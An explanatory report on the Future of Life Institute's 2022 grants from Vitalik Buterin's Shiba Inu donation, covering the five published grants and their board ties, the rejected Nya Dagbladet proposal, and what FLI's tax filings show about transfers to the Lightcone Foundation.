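# The Future of Life Institute's 2022 grants to organizations

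## The Future of Life Institute and Vitalik Buterin's donation

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a US nonprofit that works to reduce extreme risks from powerful technologies such as artificial intelligence, biotechnology and nuclear weapons. In 2022 it made grants to other organizations from a very large cryptocurrency donation that Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, had made in 2021. FLI has published five of these grants, totaling $3,733,685, or slightly more than 0.5% of the value it recorded for the donation.

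### The institute and its board

Five people founded FLI in 2014, and all five were still on its board in 2026. Max Tegmark is a physicist at MIT, and Anthony Aguirre is a cosmologist at the University of California, Santa Cruz. Jaan Tallinn co-founded Skype, Viktoriya Krakovna is a research scientist at the AI company DeepMind, and Meia Chita-Tegmark has been a postdoctoral scholar at Tufts University. FLI's *2022 Annual Report* lists Tegmark as president and Aguirre as executive director. In 2026, FLI's *Our people* page listed Aguirre as president and CEO and Tegmark as chair.

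FLI's *Our history* page dates its founding to May 2014, when it held a launch event at MIT. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge published a notice of the launch, *A new existential risk reduction organisation has launched in Cambridge, Massachusetts* (2014). Tallinn had founded that centre too, and it later received one of the five published grants. The notice includes FLI's original mission, which pairs "safeguarding life" with "developing optimistic visions of the future". The second aim predates Buterin's gift by seven years and helps explain grants that would look odd in a portfolio devoted to AI safety alone.

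FLI was small until 2021. It had run AI safety grant rounds in 2015 and 2018, the first with money from Elon Musk. In 2020 its revenue was $482,479 and its officers were unpaid, according to the tax data on ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute* page.

FLI's grantmaking centers on existential risk. Gilgallon (2021), in *FLI June 2021 Newsletter*, defined existential risks as events that could cause human extinction or "permanently and drastically curtail humanity's potential". A collapse from which civilization never recovered would count, even if many people survived it. AI existential safety is a narrower field. When FLI launched fellowships in it, Gilgallon (2021), in *FLI October 2021 Newsletter*, described it as research that analyzes how artificial intelligence could cause an existential catastrophe or that reduces this risk. Work on nuclear war or engineered pandemics can address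 existential risk without being AI existential safety.

### How Buterin came to give Shiba Inu tokens

The Shiba Inu tokens that Buterin gave away were a gift from the coin's founder, who is known only by the alias Ryoshi. Shiba Inu is a meme coin, a cryptocurrency that owes much of its price to internet jokes and enthusiasm. Ryoshi created it in August 2020 and gave Buterin half of all the coins. According to *Can Shiba Inu coin actually help solve India's COVID-19 crisis?*, a Fortune article by McGregor, Lau and Mukherji (2021), Ryoshi reasoned that the coin would "grow and survive" as long as Buterin did not sell.

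In a post on X on 13 March 2026, Buterin recalled that the paper value of the tokens had quickly passed $1 billion and that he had expected the bubble to burst soon, according to CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Distances Himself From FLI’s Push on AI Safety*. He said he hurried to exchange some of them for ether, Ethereum's own currency, and donated the proceeds to several causes. He then gave half of the remaining Shiba Inu tokens to CryptoRelief, an Indian medical relief effort, and half to FLI.

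FLI was one of several recipients. Besides the gift to the charity evaluator GiveWell, commenters in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *Vitalik Buterin just donated USD54M in ETH to GiveWell* listed about $4 million in ether for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on AI safety, and $330 million for the Methuselah Foundation, which supports research on ageing.

### Three figures for one gift

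Published accounts put Vitalik Buterin's gift to FLI at $665.8 million, about $500 million or $670.5 million. Each figure measures something different, and two come from FLI's tax return.

Most US organizations with federal tax-exempt status must file a Form 990 with the Internal Revenue Service every year. This public return covers income, spending, assets and officers' pay, and its Schedule I lists grants to domestic organizations. Intellispect's *Future Of Life Institute* page reproduces the main lines of FLI's return for 2021. FLI received $670,530,459 in contributions from all donors, including $665,882,523 in non-cash contributions, which accounts of the gift usually shorten to $665.8 million. The remaining $4.6 million, approximately, was cash. The donors are not named in these lines, but FLI calls Buterin its largest donor by far, and nothing else in its history is close to this size.

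The $665.8 million is a paper value, which for a thinly traded coin can be far more than a seller will get. For example, when Buterin gave the Indian fund more than 50 trillion Shiba Inu tokens and some other meme coins in May 2021, at an estimated value of $1.2 billion, the price of Shiba Inu fell by 33%. Kris Marszalek, the head of the exchange Crypto.com, told McGregor and colleagues that the market was too thin to absorb so many tokens and that the real dollar amount was "likely much lower".

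The third figure, roughly $500 million, is what FLI obtained by selling, and it comes from Buterin's 2026 post. The tax data make it plausible without confirming it exactly. FLI reported a net loss of $123.6 million on asset sales in 2021. It had owned only $2.4 million of assets at the start of that year, so practically the whole loss must have fallen on the donated tokens or on investments that FLI bought with the proceeds. Subtracting it from the non-cash gifts leaves about $542 million. FLI lost another $90 million on sales in 2022, and if all of that also came from the tokens the sum would drop to about $452 million. Buterin's round number lies between the two. (A fourth number, $549.5 million, sometimes turns up as well. It is FLI's total revenue for 2021, after the loss on sales.)

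Tax returns may not show who originally paid for a grant, because money can pass through a donor-advised fund, which is an account at a public charity. The charity legally owns the money and the donor recommends where it should go, so the resulting grant appears on the charity's Form 990 and not on the donor's. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) listed $10 million on its 2021 return for the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, a public charity that administers many such funds, and gave the purpose as "charitable work in support of FLI's mission". FLI's accounts show that its net assets fell from $537.1 million to $11.6 million during 2022, mostly because it gave $372.7 million in grants to charitable organizations. A charity that receives such a grant can pass the money on, so FLI's return may not show who finally paid for a given project.

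### The $25 million programme

In its newsletter of 2 July 2021 FLI announced a multi-year grants programme of $25 million, less than 4% of the recorded value of the gift. The aim was to reduce existential risk, and the announcement by the Future of Life Institute set out four ways of doing so:

- reducing the risk directly, for example by ensuring that increasingly powerful AI is aligned with humanity's interests;
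- preventing events that destabilize the world and damage cooperation between countries, such as nuclear war, engineered pandemics or an arms race in autonomous weapons;
- supporting institutions and activities that improve international cooperation;
- developing shared, positive visions of the long-term future that give people a reason to cooperate.

AI alignment is the only example under the first heading, but the other three cover much more than AI. A programme for storytellers or a project on hopeful futures fits under the last one.

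FLI planned to award Shiba Inu Grants to projects in research, education or other useful activities, and Vitalik Buterin Fellowships to people, possibly from high-school summer programmes up to postdoctoral posts. It would pay in ordinary currency and would normally fund only work connected with research institutions and other nonprofits. It would not accept unsolicited applications, but anyone could join a mailing list to hear when a competition opened.

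FLI has also described the same programme much more narrowly, calling it a "$25M multi-year AI Existential Safety Grants Program" on a podcast page. The label is accurate for the fellowships, which the episode is mostly about, but misleading when applied to everything FLI funded in 2022. This wording may be partly why people tend to treat the whole round as AI safety money.

### What FLI funded in 2022

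FLI's grantmaking in 2022 had three streams, of which the fellowships were the most directly about AI. *FLI July 2022 Newsletter* (Jones, 2022) reported that an external panel of 25 academics had chosen eight PhD fellows and one postdoctoral fellow from almost 100 applications.

Four of the PhD fellows were at the University of California, Berkeley. Erik Jenner worked on aligning very powerful AI systems with human values, and Johannes Treutlein studied whether a system keeps pursuing its intended objective in unfamiliar conditions. Alexander Pan's topics included alignment and anomaly detection, and Erik Jones studied the robustness of future machine learning systems. Usman Anwar's topics at Cambridge included how a system can infer the constraints it should respect. Stephen Casper, at MIT, worked on making AI interpretable and robust. Xin Cynthia Chen, at ETH Zurich, worked on safe reinforcement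 learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. Zhijing Jin, at a Max Planck Institute, connected language processing with the study of cause and effect, a topic less directly linked to existential safety. The postdoctoral fellow, Nisan Stiennon, worked at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI on agent foundations, the mathematical theory of how an ideal agent reasons and decides.

PhD fellows received five years of support. At universities in the US, the UK and Canada, this covered tuition, fees and a stipend of up to $40,000 a year, plus $10,000 a year for research expenses such as travel and computing. The postdoctoral fellowship paid $80,000 a year and up to $10,000 in expenses for three years, provided annual progress reports were satisfactory.

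A second stream concerned nuclear war and had no particular connection with AI. In August 2022 FLI gave its Future of Life Award to eight people who had developed or popularized the science of nuclear winter, the theory that smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests around the world. FLI then called for research proposals on the humanitarian impacts of nuclear war, asking for evidence on urban fires, the effects of smoke, agriculture and food systems. In its annual report for the year, FLI described the call as a way to update the older studies.

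The remaining stream was grants to organizations. The five that FLI has published went to an AI policy fellowship, an existential-risk research centre, a project on hopeful futures, a programme that advises screenwriters, and a biodiversity platform.

### The terms of the gift and Buterin's later criticism

FLI describes the gift as unconditional and says that part of it serves as an endowment. Its rule is that donors do not influence its positions, with an exception for Tallinn, who is also a board member. FLI states on its *Finances* page that Buterin "has no formal or informal role in our decision-making". FLI, not Buterin, is therefore responsible for the 2022 grants, although his money made them possible.

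Buterin has made the same distinction. In March 2026, he posted a response to people who kept connecting him with FLI's policy work. EtherWorld's *Vitalik Addresses Online Claims About His FLI Donation* reports that he said the donation was not an endorsement of all of FLI's positions, and that giving money does not by itself entitle a donor to take part in an institution's decisions.

Buterin said he had expected FLI to realize between $10 million and $25 million from the tokens, but the proceeds were at least 20 times as large. He also objected to FLI's shift from a broad agenda on existential risk towards political advocacy on AI. According to *Vitalik Warns of 'Authoritarian' Outcomes in AI Lobbying* (2026), he no longer considered himself aligned with FLI because its course had diverged from the technical roadmap it first presented to him. In CryptoPotato's summary, he feared that big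 political campaigns about AI safety could produce authoritarian outcomes, or a global backlash if governments and corporations fought for control of the technology.

FLI's records from the time of the gift support part of this complaint. The 2021 announcement sets out a broad agenda that includes nuclear war and pandemics as well as AI. But advocacy was already part of FLI's work. The 2021 tax return lists policy advocacy as one of its activities, along with a $124,136 salary for a director of US and international policy and a $120,000 grant to The Future Society, another nonprofit, for advocacy around the EU's AI Act. In 2022, staff costs for advocacy in Europe and the United States made up 15% of the $4.4 million that FLI reports spending on its own activities. Buterin probably saw a change of scale and emphasis by 2026 more than a new line of work.

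## The five published grants and FLI's reasons for them

FLI's largest published grant of 2022 went to a biodiversity project, and the only grant wholly about AI accounted for 12% of the money. The amounts in the table come from FLI's 2022 annual report. The last column is a judgement based on how FLI describes the recipients.

| Recipient | Amount | Share of total | Purpose | Connection with AI |
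|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wise Ancestors | $1,113,685 | 29.8% | A platform for sequencing and storing the genetic material of species together with Indigenous and local communities | None |
| Foresight Institute | $1,000,000 | 26.8% | Existential Hope, a project that builds a community around positive futures | Indirect |
| University of Cambridge | $1,000,000 | 26.8% | The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), including a five-year post for its director | One subject among several |
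| University of California, Berkeley | $450,000 | 12.1% | The AI Policy Hub, a fellowship for graduate students | Entire grant |
| University of Southern California | $170,000 | 4.6% | Hollywood, Health & Society, a programme that advises screenwriters | Part of the grant |
| Total | $3,733,685 | 100% | | |

(The individual shares add up to slightly more than 100% because of rounding.)

### Two projects with ties to FLI's board

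Wise Ancestors is a nonprofit that raises money to sequence species' genomes and store biological samples (biobanking). It divides the work into "Conservation Challenges". Donors can support a particular challenge, and laboratories can apply to do part of the research for pay. Each challenge also supports a project in which an Indigenous or local community protects a species or its habitat. In its annual report, FLI emphasizes the role of these communities, including a fair share of the benefits and the return of land stewardship to them. FLI's page for the grant, *Wise Ancestors* (2023), gives the aim as "accelerating the conservation of Earth's biodiversity for the benefit of all".

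Neither description mentions existential risk. FLI made that connection later, when it interviewed Ann Pace, the executive director of Wise Ancestors, for its podcast. The introduction to *Ann Pace on using Biobanking and Genomic Sequencing to Conserve Biodiversity* (2025) mentions a discussion of how biobanking could help humanity recover from global catastrophes. The argument is reasonable, since people could in principle use stored samples to restore species that a catastrophe had wiped out. But the podcast came out more than two years after the grant, and nothing FLI published when it made the grant shows that this was the reason.

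The founders had a more ordinary conservation motive. According to *Genomics Institute faculty and staff help create non-profit to center Indigenous Knowledge*, a December 2024 UC Santa Cruz article, the idea came from two of the university's professors, David Haussler and Anthony Aguirre, who feared that a sixth mass extinction would destroy the record of millions of years of evolution in each species' genome.

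Aguirre was also FLI's executive director in 2022. The university's article identifies him only by his chair in physics and mentions FLI's funding separately. FLI had already given the project $106,000 for a pilot and initial funding, according to its page on the earlier *Wise Ancestors* grant (2024), and the 2022 grant was more than ten times as large. FLI's descriptions of the two grants do not mention Aguirre's part in the idea or whether he took part in the decisions. An outsider therefore cannot tell whether anyone without a stake in the project judged it worth $1.1 million, though this is not evidence that Aguirre gained anything personally.

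The Cambridge grant had a similar but older connection, since Tallinn, an FLI board member, helped found CSER. FLI's *University of Cambridge* page (2023) reports that the money let the centre fund a full five-year position for its next director, Matthew Connelly, who was due to start in July 2023. It adds that the centre could not have recruited a director "of this caliber" without FLI.

That is the most specific claim about impact in the five descriptions, but it is hard to check because the page gives neither the cost of the directorship nor the centre's other income. The words "in particular" before the mention of the directorship suggest that the grant also paid for other things.

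Wise Ancestors and CSER together received $2.1 million, or 57% of the published total. Some overlap between funders and grantees is hard to avoid in a field as small as existential risk, where the same few people have started many of the organizations. Funders usually handle this by disclosing the connection and having someone else decide on the grant. FLI's grant descriptions don't disclose the connection or indicate that someone else made the decision.

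### Two grants for hopeful futures

The grants to the Foresight Institute and the University of Southern California fit FLI's founding aim of developing optimistic visions of the future, which FLI restates in its annual report as half of a "dual mission". FLI also expanded its own work on this aim in 2022 by setting up an internal division to forecast and imagine possible futures, and by running a contest with $100,000 in prizes for detailed, hopeful visions of the world in 2045. Contestants had to imagine a world with strong AI that had avoided major wars and catastrophes.

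The Foresight Institute, founded in 1987, supports the beneficial development of powerful technologies. FLI granted it $1 million for its Existential Hope project. FLI's *Foresight Institute* page (2023) says the project brings together and creates "resources, projects and organizations" to help coordinate a global community of groups with a positive view of the future. This description is vague for a grant of that size, and it includes no planned number of events, publications or members by which to judge the project later.

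FLI was much clearer about the smallest grant. Hollywood, Health & Society is a programme at the University of Southern California's Norman Lear Center that gives film and television writers accurate information for storylines on health, safety and security. FLI's *University of Southern California* page (2023) lists three aims for the grant:

- educating people about the risks of nuclear weapons;
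- educating them about irresponsible uses of AI, such as autonomous weapons;
- encouraging positive visions of a future in which people develop AI responsibly.

According to the page, screenwriters matter because entertainment has a profound effect on what audiences know and do. FLI also worked with the programme and the Writers Guild of America East on the BlueSky Screenwriting Competition, which asked for pilot scripts set in a positive future, with themes such as racial equity, climate change, peace and beneficial AI. FLI describes the competition separately from the grant, so it is unclear whether the $170,000 helped pay for it.

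### How much of the money was for AI

The AI Policy Hub at Berkeley is the one recipient that works only on AI. Two university groups run it: the AI Security Initiative at the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, and the CITRIS Policy Lab. Each year it takes a group of graduate students who research AI policy. FLI's *University of California at Berkeley* page (2023) says the fellows receive mentorship, training sessions and contact with policymakers, and present their work at a public symposium. The stated goal is to train people who will shape AI "in the public interest" and bring more diverse perspectives into the field.

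That goal is broader than AI existential safety. A fellow could study discrimination by hiring software or the use of facial recognition, which are matters of public interest but have little to do with human extinction. Based on the grant descriptions, then, at most 12% of the money was clearly for AI existential safety, unless part of the other grants also counts.

How much of the money counts as AI funding is a judgement call. Adding the entire California grant to Berkeley's brings the AI share to 17%, although one of the California grant's three aims concerns nuclear weapons. Adding the Cambridge grant brings the share to 43%. Cambridge's CSER does work on AI. In 2015 FLI awarded £1 million to CSER and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute for policy and technical research on machine intelligence, as the University of Oxford announced in *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University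 research* (2015). But the 2022 grant supported a director for the whole centre. The two papers FLI names as highlights of CSER's year are about catastrophic climate change and volcanic eruptions, and the centre advised governments on pandemics and nuclear risks as well as AI.

If the Foresight grant is included, the share rises to 70%. Foresight has a technical group on secure cooperation between humans and AI, according to FLI's *2023 Grants* page, but it also has groups on molecular machines, biotechnology, neurotechnology and space. Existential Hope concerns good futures in general. Counting the whole grant as AI funding would therefore probably overstate the share, so 70% is best read as a maximum.

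None of the five grants funded technical alignment research, which tries to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend. FLI funded this work in 2022 through separate fellowships. "Existential risk" describes the five grants better than "AI safety", although the Wise Ancestors grant fits the first label only through the argument about recovering from catastrophes.

### Gaps in the published list

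All these percentages cover only the grants that FLI chose to publish. Its *2022 Grants* page highlights "some of the institutional grants" from that year, and the annual report calls its list a selection. FLI's overview of its programmes lists "5 grants" for 2022, but this appears to be a count of the entries on the page.

The lists leave out large sums. The three entries on the *2021 Grants* page don't include the $10 million for the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. In 2022, FLI gave $372.7 million to charitable organizations, about a hundred times the published total. If even a small part of the rest went to AI projects, AI's real share could be far from 12%.

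The published reasons are limited because FLI wrote or revised them at least several months after the decisions. FLI posted four of the grant pages on 5 July 2023 and the fifth on 1 August, and its annual report refers to a European Parliament vote in June 2023. The Cambridge text was clearly written after the grant, since it describes what the centre did with FLI's support.

Most of the descriptions also explain what the recipient does, but not why FLI chose it. FLI stated its own aims for the money only in the California description. It was more explicit in all three entries for 2021 and 15 of the 16 for 2023, which begin with what the support was for, though this was often just "general support". FLI did not name the alternatives it had considered for any of the five 2022 grants, or argue that the recipient would do more good with the money than another organization would.

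### How FLI chose

FLI has described its selection process only in general terms. Its *Grantmaking work* page lists public calls and contests, collaborations that directly support FLI's own projects, and fellowships. The grant to Hollywood, Health & Society looks like a collaboration because the two organizations ran a joint screenwriting competition. How FLI chose the other four is less clear. The *2022 Grants* page lists no call for proposals, application deadline or reviewers for them. An outside panel did choose that year's fellows.

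The most detailed account of the process came out of a controversy. In January 2023 FLI had to explain why it had offered money to a foundation connected with a far-right Swedish newspaper, and in its *Statement on a controversial rejected grant proposal* (2023) it set out seven steps:

1. FLI receives a proposal.
2. It evaluates and vets the proposal.
3. It decides that it intends to make a grant.
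4. It informs the applicant of this intention.
5. It carries out due diligence, meaning further checks on the applicant.
6. It sends a legally binding grant agreement.
7. It pays the grant.

FLI said it received scores of applications in 2022. It did not explain how it received so many despite its policy of refusing unsolicited applications, though some may have been responses to its public calls. According to Expo, a Swedish anti-racist organization and media outlet, the grants team had three members, including Tegmark.

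### The Nya Dagbladet Foundation

The newspaper, Nya Dagbladet, is a small online outlet that Markus Andersson set up in 2012 and still edited in 2022. Expo calls it pro-Nazi. It had published an editorial that cast doubt on the number of Jews killed in the Holocaust, and before the 2022 Swedish election one of its editors urged readers to vote for the Nordic Resistance Movement, a violent neo-Nazi group. It also promoted ethnopluralism, the doctrine that ethnic groups should live in separate territories.

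In August 2022 the newspaper's senior editors held the first meeting of a new foundation to "promote independent journalism". FLI was considering the foundation's proposal for a media project, and that month Tegmark signed a letter of intent promising $100,000 once the foundation had registered. When a county official questioned whether the foundation's own funds of about $9,500 were enough, Andersson replied that an American foundation had approved a grant. The official declined to count money that had not arrived, but the county registered the new foundation on 20 October, after the foundation revised its stated purpose.

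FLI says it found out about the newspaper's extremism during step 5 and told the foundation in November that there would be no grant. It paid nothing. When Expo first asked about the matter on 15 December, Tegmark replied, "We have not approved grants to any person or organization in Scandinavia." He did not mention the letter. He stopped answering when Expo showed it to him, which FLI later attributed to his mother's death, also on 15 December. Shortly before Christmas, FLI's lawyers wrote to Expo that the board had decided against the grant before the press asked any questions.

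Expo published its report on 13 January 2023. Tegmark first responded publicly on the Effective Altruism Forum, where he complained about the headline and disputed the term "pro-Nazi". He pointed out that the Swedish state had registered the foundation and given the newspaper $30,000 in 2021. On 16 January he added that FLI found Nazi and pro-Nazi groups despicable and regretted that it had not understood the newspaper sooner. FLI's full statement, published two days later, was more apologetic and cited the newspaper's endorsement of ethnopluralism as one reason for the rejection.

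To explain its mistake, FLI said that it had classified the newspaper as right of center and critical of the establishment in its first screening, and that it had noticed the newspaper's opposition to stationing nuclear weapons in Sweden. FLI also said the newspaper had played down its extremism. In an email to VICE World News, Tegmark added that people now use labels such as "extremist" so casually that many accusations are open to question.

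Tegmark's brother, the journalist Per Shapiro, had written for the newspaper, which also linked to his podcast, so some critics found it hard to believe that FLI had known so little. Tegmark denied nepotism and said the newspaper had never paid his brother. FLI said the proposal included no money for Shapiro. Expo found no other link between Tegmark and the newspaper, and reported no evidence that Shapiro was involved in the application.

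Critics on the Effective Altruism Forum accused FLI of poor vetting, and many were not satisfied by its explanation. In the discussion *FLI FAQ on the rejected grant proposal controversy*, one commenter argued that a funder should already know whether a grant is a good idea by the time it does due diligence, which normally settles formalities such as whether it can legally pay the applicant. The same commenter doubted that FLI regularly promised specific sums and then withdrew them, since this would harm applicants who had made plans. Another objected that funders do not normally sign a letter saying they have "approved" a grant while they still have substantial checks to make.

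Others thought the criticism had gone too far. Rob Bensinger, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, noted that forum users had begun demanding an explanation within hours of Expo's report. Shakeel Hashim, then head of communications at the Centre for Effective Altruism, apologized for being one of them, but he still found it worrying that the proposal had got so far without anyone flagging it.

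The charge of poor vetting is well founded, and FLI itself called its vetting "insufficient". The newspaper's articles were public, so a reader of Swedish could have found the problem before anyone signed a letter. Less evidence supports the suspicion that FLI knowingly backed extremists, or that it dropped the grant only because journalists had found out. The lawyers' letter is consistent with FLI's account of a rejection in November, but both come from FLI's side, and FLI's statement does not reproduce its rejection message to the foundation.

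FLI promised more internal review, and external review where appropriate. It also said it would examine an organization's staff and history earlier, unless the organization was already well known to FLI or "clearly unexceptionable", such as a major university. These exceptions would probably have covered all five published grants. Three went to major universities, the Foresight Institute had existed for 35 years, and FLI knew Wise Ancestors through its own executive director. The change makes FLI less likely to fund an unfamiliar organization with a hidden past, but it does little about grants to projects that FLI's leaders helped to start.

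FLI brought outsiders into some of its later decisions. The Survival and Flourishing Fund organizes grant rounds in which outside "recommenders" estimate the value of giving each applicant more money. Funders decide how much weight to give each recommender, and an algorithm calculates the grants from these judgements. Tallinn was the only funder in both 2022 rounds, as the fund's announcements for the first half (2022) and the second half, *SFF-2022-H2 S-Process Recommendations* (2022), show. FLI joined him in the first half of 2023, according to the *SFF-2023-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2023).

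## What the tax filings and accounts show

About half of the $372.7 million that FLI gave to charitable organizations in 2022 went to two new nonprofits run by members of its board. The five published grants add up to 1% of that sum, and most of them probably reached their recipients through another charity.

### The annual report and the accounts

FLI's annual report gives total expenditure for 2022 as $4.4 million, far less than the $525.5 million fall in its net assets. The figures differ because the expenditure table covers only "FLI activities" such as staff, media work, events and prizes, and has no line for grants to organizations. FLI's table for 2025, on its *Finances* page, does include $26.7 million in grants.

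FLI's accounts, filed as *Statements of Financial Position* with the German parliament's lobby register, are more complete than the tax data on ProPublica. Grants made up 71% of the fall in net assets, and a $150.8 million loss on investments made up most of the rest. The tax data include only $90 million of that loss, because revenue on a Form 990 excludes losses on assets the organization has not sold.

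Even excluding the grants, the annual report and the accounts don't match. According to the accounts, FLI spent $6.3 million on its programmes and administration, $1.9 million more than the annual report's total. The annual report lists income of about $10,000, while the accounts include $21,898 in donations and $4.4 million in dividends and interest. FLI does not explain either difference. The accounts are probably the better source, since their total expenses are within $10,000 of the tax return's.

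FLI writes in the annual report that it covered the year's shortfall from its endowment. It does not mention that it had moved most of its assets to other organizations.

### Who received the $372.7 million

FLI's tax return should report these grants, on Schedule I for US organizations and Schedule F for recipients abroad. Several websites copy the Schedule I lists, sometimes under the wrong year. Kindora's *Future of Life Institute* page gives 2025 as the year of the two largest grants, $162,587,667 to the Lightcone Foundation and $25,025,000 to the Future of Life Foundation. But both recipients reported exactly these sums as 2022 income in their own returns, which are reproduced on Siviq, a database of nonprofit filings.

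The smaller grants take more work to date. Kindora lists 24 grants from four years of returns. Other copies of the returns identify the three from 2021 and the twelve from 2024, which leaves nine. Grantable, another database, counts five grants for 2022 and four for 2023, and its figures imply that the four added up to about $8.9 million. Only one combination of four among the nine does. The remaining five must be the grants for 2022:

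| Recipient | Amount | Share of total | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lightcone Foundation | $162,587,667 | 43.6% | Establishing the foundation |
| Future of Life Foundation | $25,025,000 | 6.7% | Establishing and funding the foundation |
| Improve the News Foundation | $2,950,000 | 0.8% | Improving the "informational ecosystem" |
| Biocomplexity Survival Alliance | $1,113,685 | 0.3% | Launching the Wise Ancestors platform |
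| Good Ventures Foundation | $161,865 | Under 0.1% | An AI fellowship programme for machine learning researchers |
| Not identified | $180,871,303 | 48.5% | Unknown |
| Total | $372,709,520 | 100% | |

The last of the five is the only one with a stated purpose that is specifically about AI.

The original Schedules I and F for 2022 should explain the unidentified $180.9 million, but a search found neither. The databases may have missed an entry, so this is not evidence that FLI failed to report the money.

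Some possible recipients can't have received it. Lightcone and the Future of Life Foundation reported no contributions in 2022 beyond the sums in the table. The Beneficial AI Foundation, another nonprofit with Tegmark as president, had no revenue that year, according to Cause IQ.

The recipient could be foreign, because the lists cover only US organizations, but that would be unusual. FLI's foreign grants came to $50,000 in 2021, according to Intellispect, and about $1 million in 2024, according to Siviq. Without the recipient's name, nobody can work out what share of FLI's 2022 grants went to AI safety, or how much of the money left the control of FLI's directors.

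### Lightcone and the Future of Life Foundation

The Lightcone Foundation works as an endowment. It was new in 2022 and had no employees. FLI gave it $112.6 million in publicly traded securities and, judging by the total, about $50 million in cash. Lightcone made one grant of $10 million and ended the year with $147.7 million, mostly in publicly traded securities, with smaller amounts in hedge funds and privately held companies.

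Lightcone is legally a supporting organization, a charity that exists to support another charity. It supports the Future of Life Foundation, whose stated mission includes developing and supporting institutions that reduce extreme risks from technology. The foundation spent nothing in 2022. According to its return on Siviq, the $25 million was for research and operations from 2023 onwards. The same return describes supporting the foundation as the main activity of FLI, the older of the two organizations.

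Tegmark, Aguirre, Chita-Tegmark and Tallinn made up the whole board of each new organization. They were also four of FLI's five directors; the fifth was Krakovna. Tegmark and Chita-Tegmark are married, which the foundation disclosed in its return. Lightcone also disclosed a family relationship between its president and treasurer.

Lightcone and the foundation had the same four directors, but on their tax returns Lightcone counted only one of them as independent, while the foundation counted all four. Lightcone reported the salaries that three of them received from FLI, and the foundation reported no such pay. The foundation also answered "no" to the question of whether it had received a grant from a related organization (a separate legal body under common control), although FLI had described its $25 million as such a grant.

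These look like mistakes rather than concealment, since the foundation named FLI as a related organization elsewhere in the same return. They are still a reason for caution, because organizations fill in the Form 990 themselves. The amounts here are more trustworthy because the giver and the recipients separately reported the same figures.

A transfer to Lightcone is not yet spending on a cause, and adding Lightcone's later grants to FLI's $372.7 million would count the same dollars twice. Charities often keep an endowment in a separate legal body, and these returns contain no evidence that the directors took the money for themselves.

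### How the published grants were probably paid

Only one of the five published grants appears in the list for 2022. The listed recipient is the Biocomplexity Survival Alliance in Scotts Valley, California, but the amount matches the grant FLI published for Wise Ancestors, and the stated purpose mentions the Wise Ancestors platform. FLI apparently paid this grant directly.

The other four grants, worth $2.62 million together, are absent. If FLI paid the Foresight Institute and the two Californian universities directly, they should be on its Schedule I, which covers US organizations that receive more than $5,000 in a year. A direct payment to Cambridge would belong on Schedule F. The databases may omit the three American grants along with whatever explains the $180.9 million.

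A donor-advised fund is a more likely explanation. Lightcone's $10 million grant in 2022 went to the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. Lightcone said in its return that it sets up a donor-advised fund there and "closely advises and monitors the distribution of the funds". FLI had given the same charity $10 million in 2021 and described the purpose in almost the same words. Either sum would have covered the four grants nearly four times over.

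FLI labels every grant in its annual report "Amount recommended", which would fit this route because donors only recommend grants from such a fund. But the label is weak evidence by itself. It also appears on the Wise Ancestors grant and on a $487,000 grant described on FLI's *Bureau of Investigative Journalism* page (2026), so it may just be a standard heading on FLI's website.

FLI made some of its later grants through intermediaries. In 2024 it gave the Silicon Valley Community Foundation $2.5 million for several named projects, including Encode, Tarbell and The Elders. Earlier, apparently in 2023, it paid $292,264 to CAF America, a charity that passes donations on to other organizations, to support recipients including Teesside University in England. The Cambridge money could have gone through a similar arrangement.

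No document confirms that any of the four grants took this route, so it remains an inference. The Silicon Valley charity's tax return could show whether it paid the grants, but it would not normally show who recommended each one.

If the inference is right, the money for four of the published grants would already be included in a larger transfer, either FLI's 2021 grant to the Silicon Valley charity or its 2022 grant to Lightcone. The 1% figure would then compare the size of the published grants with what FLI gave in 2022, rather than measure their share of it.

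### Board ties and conflict rules

ProPublica's summary of FLI's 2022 return includes the note "Reported conflict of interest transactions" but gives no details. The note doesn't appear for any other year of FLI's filings. Form 990 covers loans, grants and business dealings that involve directors, officers or their relatives, and many such transactions are legitimate. The note is a reason to read the full return, but it isn't evidence of wrongdoing. Lightcone reported that it had identified no conflicts of interest that year.

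FLI also paid its leaders much more in 2022. Tegmark received $466,421, Aguirre $391,144 and Chita-Tegmark $91,827. In 2021, Aguirre received $62,118 and the other two received nothing. FLI reported in its 2024 return that independent board members set pay by looking at similar posts at US nonprofits of comparable size and at the person's previous earnings. This is a normal safeguard, but the return does not show whether FLI used it in 2022.

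Tallinn took no pay from FLI, but he had helped to found the Cambridge centre, which raises the question of whether he should have had a say in its $1 million grant. FLI's general answer is that he follows the same conflict rules as the four other directors with whom he makes decisions. It now describes him as a past donor and has removed the exception for him that appeared on an earlier version of its *Finances* page.

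FLI adopted its current *Conflict of Interest Policy* (2024) on 24 February 2024, so it did not apply to the 2022 grants, though FLI may have had an earlier policy. Its stated purpose is to protect FLI when a transaction might benefit "the private interest of an officer or director". A grant to a university centre does not obviously do that, even if a director helped to start the centre. The worry about the Cambridge and Wise Ancestors grants is more about favouritism than private profit. Directors may overrate projects they helped to create, and a rule against self-dealing may not cover this.

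A later grant suggests that FLI may define conflicts of interest narrowly. In 2024 every director and officer filed a disclosure statement, and the full board reviewed them. FLI reported no conflicts, although it gave Wise Ancestors another $169,000 that year. FLI's accounts for 2025 list its executive director, Aguirre, as a member of the Wise Ancestors board but don't say when he joined. Either he had not yet joined in 2024, or FLI did not count his connection with the project as a conflict.

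### The audited accounts for 2025

By 2025 Lightcone was paying for nearly everything FLI did. FLI's audited *Financial Statements* for that year list $45.2 million in grants from Lightcone and show that a single donor provided 99% of revenue. FLI spent $46.2 million, including $26.7 million on grants to charitable organizations and $17.6 million on its other programmes. It ended the year with net assets of $4.3 million.

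FLI's own balance sheet therefore understates its resources. It showed very few assets after 2022 because the endowment was held elsewhere, and in 2025 FLI could still spend more than ten times its year-end net assets. On its *Finances* page, FLI attributes the money to "our funds functioning as an endowment" and does not name Lightcone.

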